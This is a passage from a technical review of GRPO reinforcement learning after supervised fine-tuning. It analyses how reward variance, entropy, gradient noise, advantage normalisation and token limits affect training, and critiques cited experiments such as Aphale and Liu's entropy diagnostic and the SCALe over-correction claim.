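With eight rollouts and p = 0.02, the expected variance is about a thirteenth of its value at p = 0.5. Only 15% of groups contain a correct rollout, and nearly all of those contain exactly one. Aphale and Liu conclude that a model in this state can't recover through larger groups alone, because doubling the group size only halves the threshold. That seems too strong, since using 64 rollouts would raise the share of groups with a correct rollout from 15% to 73%, although it would take eight times as much sampling.

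The share of all-wrong groups rises gradually as p falls past the threshold. With eight rollouts, it is 19% at p = 0.187, 50% at 0.083 and 85% at 0.02. Above a matching upper threshold of p = 0.917, most groups are all correct.

The variance formula describes advantages before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that after the division, the advantages in any mixed group (one with both correct and wrong rollouts) have a variance of almost exactly 1. So a group with one success counts as much as a group with four, and the share of mixed groups is the better measure of signal for standard GRPO. That share falls by a factor of about 7 between p = 0.5 and p = 0.02, compared with 13 for the expected variance.

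### Why the average success rate misleads

Each problem has its own success rate p, and averaging these rates can hide a complete lack of training signal. If a model solves each of ten problems half the time, then with eight rollouts per problem the expected reward variance is 0.219 for every problem, and 99% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. If the model instead always solves five of the problems and never solves the other five, the average success rate is still 0.5, but every group has zero variance and GRPO gets no training signal.

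For any set of problems, the average of p(1 − p) is

$$\overline{p(1-p)} = \bar p\,(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p)$$

where Var(p) is the variance of the success rates from problem to problem. In the first case it is zero, and in the second it is 0.25, which cancels the other term exactly. Putting the average success rate into the formula thus overstates the reward variance whenever problems differ in difficulty.

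A model with low entropy writes nearly the same solution to a problem every time, so it gets that problem either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) observed this during SFT in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 30,000 mathematics examples and sampled 100 solutions per test problem from successive checkpoints. The average success rate kept rising, but the rates for individual problems moved towards 0 and 1. The solutions also contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps.

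This pattern explains how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. The model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solves and stops solving those it used to solve only occasionally. The effect was weaker when Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a broader reasoning dataset. Pass@k kept rising, but more slowly than pass@1.

SFT doesn't have to reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that a fine-tuned model can be less or more varied than its training examples, and that with enough data its diversity approaches that of the examples. More passes over a small dataset could therefore have a different effect from adding more data.

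Entropy is also an unreliable guide to reward variance. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of only −0.14 between the two when training language models to act in games and other interactive tasks. Differently worded solutions can all contain the same mistake, and nearly identical ones can differ in the step that decides the answer.

### Reward variance and gradient noise

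Some researchers blame poor reinforcement learning on low variance in the rewards within a group, while others blame high variance in the update, which changes at random depending on which rollouts the model samples. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this second kind, called gradient noise, as the well-known weakness of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Subtracting a baseline, such as the group's mean reward, reduces the noise.

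To see how the two are related, let h be the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, meaning the change in parameters that would make the rollout more probable. Let Δ be the average h of correct rollouts minus the average h of wrong ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update from one group is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}\,\Delta$$

The expected reward variance thus sets the size of the useful signal. For the noise, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a formula that assumes the size of a rollout's gradient is unrelated to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the update is

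$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g^2}\,\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the gradient's size from one rollout to the next. The same p(1 − p) appears in both formulas, so a problem that the model solves half the time gives both the strongest signal and the most noise. But the signal grows in proportion to the reward variance, while the typical size of the noise grows only with its square root. The last column below gives the ratio of the two, leaving out the constants Δ and σ.

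| Success rate | Rollouts | Reward variance | Variance of the update | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.219 | 0.0273 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 0.246 | 0.0038 | 3.97 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.017 | 0.0021 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 64 | 0.019 | 0.0003 | 1.11 |

Adding rollouts barely changes the reward variance but greatly reduces the gradient noise. Nguyen and colleagues use this to allocate a fixed number of rollouts among prompts, giving more to those with noisier updates. Dropping the noisy prompts would be counterproductive, since prompts with no noise under this formula also have no signal. For GRPO with the division, *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) finds that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the group size and with the share of mixed groups.

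Wang and colleagues used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, to test whether prompts with more reward variance are more useful for training. At each step they sorted the prompts by reward variance and split them into quarters, and each of four runs trained on a different quarter. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the most variance, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two with the least.

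Reward variance helps only if it reflects something the model did. In a game where the player sometimes slips at random, two equally good attempts can earn different rewards. Wang and colleagues found that selecting prompts with high reward variance helped when up to half of the moves were random, but not when 80% or more were. A program that checks mathematical answers has no such randomness, although a lucky guess can still earn a reward.

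### The earlier theory of vanishing gradients

The link between low reward variance and slow learning predates GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient of the expected reward V for a single prompt x:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\text{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here L is the output length, γ measures how strongly the model's raw scores for each token respond to a change in its parameters, and STD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible responses. If STD(r) falls to an eighth of its value, the limit falls to a quarter, even if the average reward is far from its maximum.

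The theorem concerns the exact expected gradient, so sampling more rollouts can't remove the problem. To confirm this, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks where they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still learned examples with low initial reward variance very slowly, while SFT learned them quickly. In a simplified mathematical model, the time reinforcement learning needed grew at least as fast as 1/STD², compared with ln(1/STD) for SFT. For a standard deviation of 0.01, those expressions are 10,000 and 4.6.

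In these experiments, SFT before reinforcement learning helped, while raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or an entropy bonus didn't. On a dataset of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. After a short SFT phase with 1% of the labelled examples, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. SFT helped at least partly by reducing the number of prompts with almost no reward variance.

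This fits the pattern Dang and colleagues saw later in SFT. A little SFT can produce the first successes on problems the model had never solved, and further SFT can then push the success rates on many problems toward 0% or 100%. Reward variance also depends on the reward. A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), points out that the same reward can vary widely for one starting policy and hardly at all for another.

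### Longer SFT on two coding models

Aphale and Liu tested whether too much SFT makes GRPO fail. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 programming problems with short reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took five Qwen checkpoints, after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, and four DeepSeek checkpoints from the same range. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per group and no KL term. A rollout received a reward only if its program passed every test. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

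The evaluation used 40 problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. The models generated 20 samples per problem every 50 steps during GRPO, and the highest pass@10 was recorded. They also generated 128 samples per problem before and after GRPO. The figures are averages over the three seeds.

| Model and SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL, 128 samples | Pass@10 after RL, 128 samples |
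|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
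| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

On Qwen, longer SFT raised pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187 before reinforcement learning (RL) but lowered peak pass@10 during RL from 0.806 to 0.481. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have chosen the worst one for GRPO. This reversal did not occur on DeepSeek, where all four checkpoints finished close together.

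Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen result as a cycle with five steps:

1. Long SFT lowers the model's entropy.
2. The rollouts in each group become nearly identical, and pass@1 falls towards zero.
3. Most groups then have zero reward variance.
4. GRPO's updates become negligible, so the model can't move towards correct solutions.
5. Leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay (a setting that slowly shrinks the parameters) erode the model's ability further, and the cycle repeats.

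The main example is one seed of the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint. Its pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50, just above the threshold of 0.083, to 0.020 at step 200, well below it. The DeepSeek checkpoints all started with a pass@1 more than four times the threshold.

### Does low reward variance explain the collapse?

The Qwen results are evidence that something goes wrong after long SFT, but one of several problems with the five-step explanation is that the checkpoint that did worst began with the most favourable average. Its pass@1 of 0.187 gives an expected variance of 0.133, with 19% of groups all wrong. For the checkpoint that reached the highest peak, the figures are 0.112 and 27%. Across the 15 Qwen runs, higher calculated variance tended to go with lower peak pass@10 (rank correlation −0.75). The calculation uses only the average, so the true variance could still have been lower after long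 SFT if success rates had moved towards 0 and 1.

The timing is also hard to explain, because pass@1 more than halved, to 0.085, by step 50, before it had crossed the threshold. Identical rollouts would push success rates toward 0 or 1 but would not obviously lower the average. Weight decay can't do much either at GRPO's learning rate of one millionth. With AdamW, the optimizer used for SFT, even a decay setting of 0.1 would shrink the parameters by only 0.004% over 400 steps. Pass@10 later rose from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400, which is surprising for a policy that Aphale and Liu describe as effectively frozen.

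The scores at the lowest point suggest that the rollouts weren't nearly identical either. With 20 samples on each of 40 problems, a pass@1 of 0.020 means 16 of the 800 samples were correct. For pass@10 to be 0.176, those 16 must have been spread over 12 problems, with eight solved once and four solved twice. If the model had written the same program each time, the successes would have been concentrated on one problem. The actual spread is close to what a 2% chance of success on every problem would produce. A fault that affected all problems alike, such as damaged formatting or truncated programs, could cause this, but it can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

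The 85% share of groups without signal at that point is an estimate from putting 0.020 into the formula, not a count of GRPO's actual groups. The 0.020 is an average over HumanEval+ problems, but GRPO trained on a different set. That set contained only problems that the 2.9-epoch checkpoint had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts, so its success rates could have been quite different.

Another possible cause is that GRPO damaged the model. When GRPO makes wrong rollouts less probable, it can also affect correct ones that contain much of the same text. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct responses sometimes barely rose, or even fell. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the probability of correct responses declined slowly and then dropped sharply as the gradients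 exploded, so the collapse involved large updates rather than negligible ones. Low entropy could worsen this effect by giving correct and wrong rollouts more text in common. Logging the gradient's size and the number of mixed groups would help show which explanation is right.

### Two evaluations that disagree

The evaluation with 128 samples gives a much weaker result. Pass@10 fell during GRPO at all five Qwen SFT lengths, by 0.017 to 0.148. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint still lost the most, but it finished only 0.044 behind the 1.0-epoch checkpoint, or fewer than two of the 40 problems. The gap was 0.325, or 13 problems, when measured by peak pass@10. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint had the best final result.

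Using the peak score explains only part of this difference. For one seed, the 1.0-epoch run reached 0.824 and stayed within 5% of that until the end, but the average for this SFT length in the larger evaluation was 0.597. The 5.8-epoch run with the same seed ended at 0.331, while the larger evaluation's average for that length was 0.553. The pass@k estimator is unbiased, so drawing more samples shouldn't systematically shift the scores, especially not in opposite directions. Aphale and Liu don't explain the discrepancy.

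A fall in pass@10 isn't always a failure, since GRPO is meant to raise pass@1. The 1.0-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 was about 0.28 to 0.34 during GRPO, roughly twice its starting value, while the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's was 0.020. This gap is better evidence of harm than the final pass@10 scores.

### The two-stage diagnostic

Aphale and Liu propose two checks to avoid wasting computation on checkpoints that will fail. Before GRPO, a developer measures entropy and treats a value below 0.18 as a warning. During GRPO, the developer stops the run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 saves 62.5% of a 400-step run.

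Both checks measure entropy only at the first generated token. All the models had learned to begin with a think tag, so unless the prompt already contained that tag, the measurement would mostly show how reliably the model started with it. Even if the prompt did contain it, entropy at the first word of the reasoning is weak evidence of how varied the later steps are.

Entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10 across the 15 Qwen runs. But SFT length affected both, so other quantities that change with SFT length would also correlate with peak pass@10. Pass@1, for example, had a slightly stronger, negative correlation. Among the three middle checkpoints, the one with the highest average entropy had the lowest peak pass@10.

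Aphale and Liu set the cutoffs using the Qwen runs themselves, and even there the checks misclassified some checkpoints. For the seed they used, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint passed both checks, even though its average peak was the second worst. The first check flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, even though it had the second-best peak and the best final score. On DeepSeek, the average entropy at 5.8 epochs was just above the cutoff, but the reported range means that at least one of the three seeds was below it, even though GRPO worked well at that checkpoint.

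They also estimate that choosing a better checkpoint would raise final pass@10 by 0.090, based on a comparison of the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with the 1.9-epoch one, which the entropy check would have flagged. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest entropy, at 1.0 epochs, would have raised it by 0.044.

### The failed remedies

Aphale and Liu tried two ways to rescue the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, each with one seed. One added a KL term to GRPO with a weight of 0.01, and peak pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461. The same change lowered the 1.0-epoch checkpoint's peak from 0.824 to 0.684. They didn't try other weights.

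The other remedy was label smoothing during SFT, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the example's next token and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. This raised entropy, and pass@1 before GRPO reached 0.600, the highest of any Qwen run. Yet peak pass@10 during GRPO was 0.214, the lowest of all.

Their explanation is that smoothing adds entropy by making useless tokens more probable, at the expense of correct ones. But pass@1 more than tripled before GRPO, so smoothing evidently didn't make correct programs rarer. Pass@1 also can't exceed pass@10, so the success rate must have fallen from 0.600 to 0.214 or less by the first evaluation at step 50. Low reward variance is an unlikely cause, since at an average success rate of 0.6 most groups would contain both correct and incorrect programs, unless the rates on individual problems were nearly all very close to 0 or 1. Either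 GRPO damaged the model very quickly or the evaluations before and during GRPO weren't comparable.

Raising entropy more selectively may work better. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains the model partly on a softened version of its own predictions and reports better results than ordinary SFT both before and after reinforcement learning.

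Other experiments give less reason to expect higher entropy alone to help. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared SFT with another first stage that left much higher entropy. After the same GRPO training on geometry problems, pass@16 was between 72.4% and 73.5% for all starting points, with no clear difference between them. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two SFT checkpoints began GRPO with similar reward and entropy, but one finished with higher reward and kept more of its entropy.

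### Counting groups without signal

Instead of relying on entropy, a developer can use data GRPO already has to count the groups in which every response gets the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends logging the share of such groups from the first step, because training can stop making progress while other measurements look normal.

The share of zero-variance groups partly predicts how training will go. He and colleagues ran 245 configurations of GRPO on mathematics problems, and the share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can all affect accuracy in other ways. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, the share stayed below 35% in stable runs. In runs that collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy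 fell.

But training isn't necessarily failing when most groups have zero variance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, found zero variance in 59% of the 16,882 steps they logged from a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems. The share rose from 54% early on to 62% late in the run. Some rise is normal as a model learns to solve its training problems every time, so it would help to count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

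## Over-correction during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning over-corrects when it changes a habit learned in SFT so strongly that reasoning or accuracy suffers. Perek and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their models, and they use it to explain why SCALe works better when the reasoning weight falls during training. They argue that SFT with a constant weight leaves reasoning noisy and poorly separated from the answer. Because GRPO's rewards depend on the tags and the answer, its training signal then has high variance. As a result, GRPO can over-correct the reasoning or cut it short, and accuracy drops slightly.

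### The fixed-weight ablation

Perek and colleagues ran GRPO from three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one trained with the uniform loss, one with fixed weights and one with the full schedule.

| Test | Loss used in SFT | After SFT | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Uniform | 85.00 | 85.08 | +0.08 |
| ScienceQA | Fixed weights | 85.18 | 84.23 | −0.95 |
| ScienceQA | SCALe | 85.52 | 85.82 | +0.30 |
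| IconQA | Uniform | 71.38 | 74.26 | +2.88 |
| IconQA | Fixed weights | 71.55 | 74.13 | +2.58 |
| IconQA | SCALe | 71.91 | 75.58 | +3.67 |

On both tests, the fixed-weight model scored slightly higher than the uniform one before GRPO but lower after it. The scheduled model scored higher than both after GRPO.

GRPO also lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy after SFT with the uniform loss, by 0.6 points on ScienceQA and 0.5 on IconQA. Across all the models, accuracy fell in three of the eight GRPO runs that started without a schedule and in none of the six that started with one. If the schedule made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance of all three falls occurring in the runs without one.

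The drops are small. The fixed-weight model lost 0.95 points on ScienceQA, or 19 questions out of 2,017. If GRPO changed whether the model was right on just 5% of the questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.0 point. There is stronger evidence for a gap between the fixed-weight and scheduled models after GRPO, especially on IconQA, where the gap is 1.45 points, but each figure comes from a single training run.

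Gemma's result on IconQA looks most like over-correction. GRPO nearly eliminated responses without answer tags, which should have raised accuracy. Accuracy fell instead, so the model must have got slightly fewer questions right among those it was already answering. When GRPO started from the SCALe checkpoint, it improved both the format and the answers.

Perek and colleagues report accuracy and missing tags, but not reward variance, gradient noise, reasoning length or the size of GRPO's updates. Their explanation is therefore a conjecture. They also don't report missing tags for the fixed-weight model.

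The order of the results is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that poor separation between reasoning and answer caused the damage. If it did, the uniform loss should do worst, because it puts almost no weight on the closing think tag. But after GRPO the fixed-weight model was the worst of the three on both tests, even though fixed weights put nearly as much weight on that tag as the schedule does.

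### How a missing tag can count as much as a wrong answer

With this reward, GRPO can over-correct a small formatting error because it divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each correct tag earns 0.25 and a correct answer earns 1, so a perfect rollout scores 2.0. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are perfect, and the eighth gives the right answer but omits the closing reasoning tag, so it scores 1.75. The mean is 1.969 and the standard deviation is 0.083, which gives the eighth rollout an advantage of −0.219 / 0.083 = −2.65. If it instead had every tag correct but a wrong answer, it would get the same advantage, although it would lose four times as much reward.

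| The one imperfect rollout in eight | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, one tag missing | 1.75 | −2.65 | −0.22 |
| Wrong answer, all tags correct | 1.00 | −2.65 | −0.88 |
| Cut off during its reasoning | 0.25 | −2.65 | −1.53 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in seriousness between errors. GRPO also applies the advantage of −2.65 to every token in the rollout, so a missing tag makes sound reasoning in that rollout less probable.

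This extreme case arises only when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Suppose instead that four rollouts are perfect, three have wrong answers, and one has the right answer but lacks a tag. The advantages are +0.87 for the perfect rollouts, −1.27 for the wrong ones and +0.33 for the one missing a tag, so GRPO still reinforces the reasoning in that last rollout. Tag errors therefore matter most on problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. ScienceQA may have produced many groups in which every answer was right, since the Qwen models already answered about 85% of the test questions correctly.

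The meaning of "high-variance" in the explanation is less clear. It presumably refers to gradient noise, since reward variance within a group usually helps GRPO. But noise pushes the model in random directions, so consistently shorter reasoning needs a systematic cause, such as the tag reward or a length limit.

SFT could still affect how strongly GRPO acts on a tag. Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, show that a token's gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A checkpoint that gives the closing reasoning tag a probability of 0.5 would thus get an update about 50 times as large at that token as one that gives it 0.99. In their runs, giving improbable tokens less weight made the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) spike less often.

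### Removing the division

If dividing by the standard deviation causes the overreaction, leaving out that step should help. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this variant, called Dr. GRPO, for a different reason, which was that the division gives some questions more weight than others depending on their difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods by how they treat the standard deviation. DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, so it would keep the group in the tag example if the standard deviation were computed from total reward, but not if it were computed only from whether the answers were correct.

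*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the division. Wang trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. The models earned 10 points for completing a task and at most 0.1 points per attempt for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the prediction rewards differed, and the division turned those small differences into large advantages. By the end, the models predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

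Wang then varied the weight on the prediction reward from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and every run collapsed. Removing only the division restored success to the level of training without the extra reward.

A tag reward is probably less dangerous than a prediction reward, because tag scores stop varying once every rollout has all its tags. Prediction scores kept varying as long as the model kept moving through different situations. GRPO came close to producing all the tags in every rollout on IconQA, but some responses on ScienceQA still lacked answer tags.

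Removing the division can also go wrong. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and a smaller one for format. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
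| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model learned to make better calls but never learned the format. GDPO, the proposed alternative, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. It did best here, but it wouldn't reduce the penalty in the tag example, because the tag scores alone would still give the one rollout that differs an advantage of −2.65 before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

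*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division hurt when rewards were noisy and close together but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. A plain right-or-wrong reward is sparse and exact. Partial credit for tags adds small differences that the division can magnify, even though the tag check itself is exact.

### The 1,024-token limit

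The length limit is a simpler explanation for shortened reasoning. Perek and colleagues stopped GRPO rollouts at 1,024 tokens, compared with 8,192 in SFT, so a rollout could be cut off on its way to the right answer and score almost nothing. GRPO would therefore favour shorter reasoning regardless of which loss the model had been trained with.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a model shortening its responses to fit a token limit. About 40% of rollouts initially exceeded the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens and scored zero. Early in training, accuracy rose because fewer rollouts were truncated, and the completed responses became more accurate only after about step 100. Excluding truncated rollouts from the update slowed the shortening. *PAEC* (2026) reports a similar adaptation with a limit of 3,072 tokens, which about a tenth of responses exceeded at the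 start.

A limit on response length can also create the kind of noise that Perek and colleagues describe. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced that algorithm, notes that penalizing truncated responses can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Other results suggest that this matters most when the limit is short. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, found substantial benefits from leaving truncated responses out of training with a limit of 8,000 tokens. But in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), training with a limit of 32,000 tokens went better when truncated responses were kept and penalized.

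*ORION* (2025) used SFT to teach a model a compact, symbolic style of reasoning. When GRPO then limited responses to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the model drifted back to the long-winded reasoning it had used before SFT. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it kept the compact style. A short limit could thus preserve or break what SFT had taught, depending on how long the SFT examples were.

The 1,024-token limit may not have affected many rollouts in the SCALe experiments. The complete responses that Perek and colleagues print are only a few hundred tokens long, so rollouts that reached the limit may mostly have been repeating themselves, and penalizing those seems desirable. The limit would explain the fixed-weight result only if the fixed-weight model reached it more often than the scheduled one. The paper doesn't report the share of truncated rollouts for either model.

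### Where reinforcement learning has overturned supervised habits

Reinforcement learning can quickly overturn a habit learned in supervised fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, a model for English and Indian languages. After SFT, Evon answered in English for 8.7% of a set of reading questions in Indian languages. After 40 steps of GRPO on other tasks, that share rose to 91.7%, and its F1 score fell from 36.5 to 17.2. Evon's developers attribute the lower score mainly to the change of language, though they don't rule out some loss of ability.

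None of the rewards concerned language, but English rollouts earned 0.17 more on average. Almost all of this difference came from two tasks that involved structured output and workplace tools. Because the difference was consistent, it could steadily push the model toward English.

The Evon developers also saw reasoning disappear. In an experimental branch, they trained the model against a second model that judged its responses without seeing the reasoning, and added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. This over-correction came from an explicit reward for brevity, which Perek and colleagues didn't use.

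Training can also improve an easy reward while a harder one gets worse. *GDPO* describes a mathematics experiment with separate rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The experiment started from models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's long solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 55.4% to 50.2% under standard GRPO. Giving the length reward only for correct answers reduced the drop to about 2 points. Tags are also easy to learn, so GRPO might improve them first while the answers get worse, as seems to have happened with Gemma on IconQA.

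GRPO can do much more damage when the reward doesn't match the task. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target image. SFT on expert routes brought its success rate to 44.2%. GRPO with a reward for matching the expert's next action, one step at a time, then reduced it to 26.2%. Another SFT checkpoint, which could see its earlier views, went from 50.8% to 51.4% when the reward covered whole attempts. In the SCALe experiments, the answer reward uses the same exact-match test as the evaluation, so this kind of mismatch is less likely.

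### When undoing supervised training helps

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model by reversing some effects of SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalization. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, even though accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss but generally didn't exceed the early peak, and it somewhat reduced accuracy under the training rule.

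The same pattern appeared on a broader set of tests unrelated to the training problems. Qwen-2.5-7B's average score fell from 55.3 at its best SFT checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.6.

In the card game, recovery worked only from checkpoints that solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. Jin and colleagues argue that outside this range, rewards are so lopsided that the advantages have high variance and the updates become unstable. Their explanation resembles the SCALe one, except that they examined the advantages and found them more balanced at the checkpoints where recovery worked. The imbalance also came from how often the model succeeded rather than how clearly it separated reasoning from answers.

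Success rates before GRPO only partly explain the SCALe results. Qwen started at about 85% on ScienceQA, just outside the range, and gained little or lost accuracy. It started at about 71% on IconQA and gained 2.6 to 3.7 points. However, Gemma started at 65% on IconQA with the uniform loss and lost accuracy.

In several other studies, reinforcement learning changed the model too little after SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared a mathematics model after 2 and after 32 epochs of SFT. The 32-epoch model had much larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its parameters moved less and its reward improved less. One possible reason is that successive gradients pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out. If so, a noisy signal would lead to too little correction rather than too much.

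In two studies of vision-language models, GRPO produced better final results when it started from the base model than when it followed SFT. In *SFT or RL?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 10,000 reasoning examples began GRPO with a higher reward than the same model without SFT, but finished at about 0.35, compared with 0.5 without SFT. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), SFT on reasoning traces lowered scores on three video benchmarks, and GRPO then changed them by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. Applying GRPO directly to the base model gave final scores 2.9 to 6.9 points higher. The developers blame low-quality traces, whose effects GRPO evidently did not do enough to correct.

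### Measurements that would test the explanation

To test the SCALe explanation, researchers could first repeat the fixed-weight and scheduled runs with several random seeds to check whether GRPO lowers accuracy without the schedule. They could then measure gradient noise by drawing many separate batches of rollouts from each SFT checkpoint, without updating it, and comparing how much the gradients vary between batches. If the explanation is right, the fixed-weight checkpoint should produce noisier gradients. If the two are equally noisy, the schedule must help in some other way.

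Logging tag and answer rewards separately during GRPO would show how many groups contain rollouts that differ only in their tags. Reasoning length should also be measured separately for rollouts that finish and those that reach the length limit, because the overall average would also fall if the model stopped repeating itself. If over-correction is occurring, finished reasoning should get shorter or lose useful steps, and accuracy among complete responses should then fall.

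How far GRPO moves the model also matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the starting policy predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking this divergence together with the gradient norm. In a successful run in that paper, the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084, while in a run that barely moved the policy it reached only 0.003. These values won't carry over directly to other models, but if the fixed-weight model hardly moved from its starting point, over-correction would be unlikely to explain its lower score.

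Changing one part of the training at a time would separate the possible causes. Running GRPO from the same fixed-weight checkpoint with an 8,192-token limit would test the effect of truncation. Removing the division would test whether GRPO overreacts to missing tags, provided the model still learned the format. Removing the tag reward would test whether tags matter at all. If the fixed-weight model still lost accuracy in all three runs and the scheduled one didn't, the cause would have to be SFT's effect on the reasoning itself.

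## Reasoning length across the two stages

SFT teaches a model how long to reason as well as what to write. Each example shows where its reasoning stops, so the model learns how likely the closing think tag should be at every earlier position. The lengths of the examples therefore largely set the length of the first rollouts in reinforcement learning.

The same base model can start reinforcement learning with very different response lengths, depending on whether it was fine-tuned first. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeReason* that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote about 1,200 tokens per response at that point, while a fine-tuned version wrote about 4,200 on the hardest problems. In *ORION*, SFT on a compact notation cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from about 5,800 tokens to 160.

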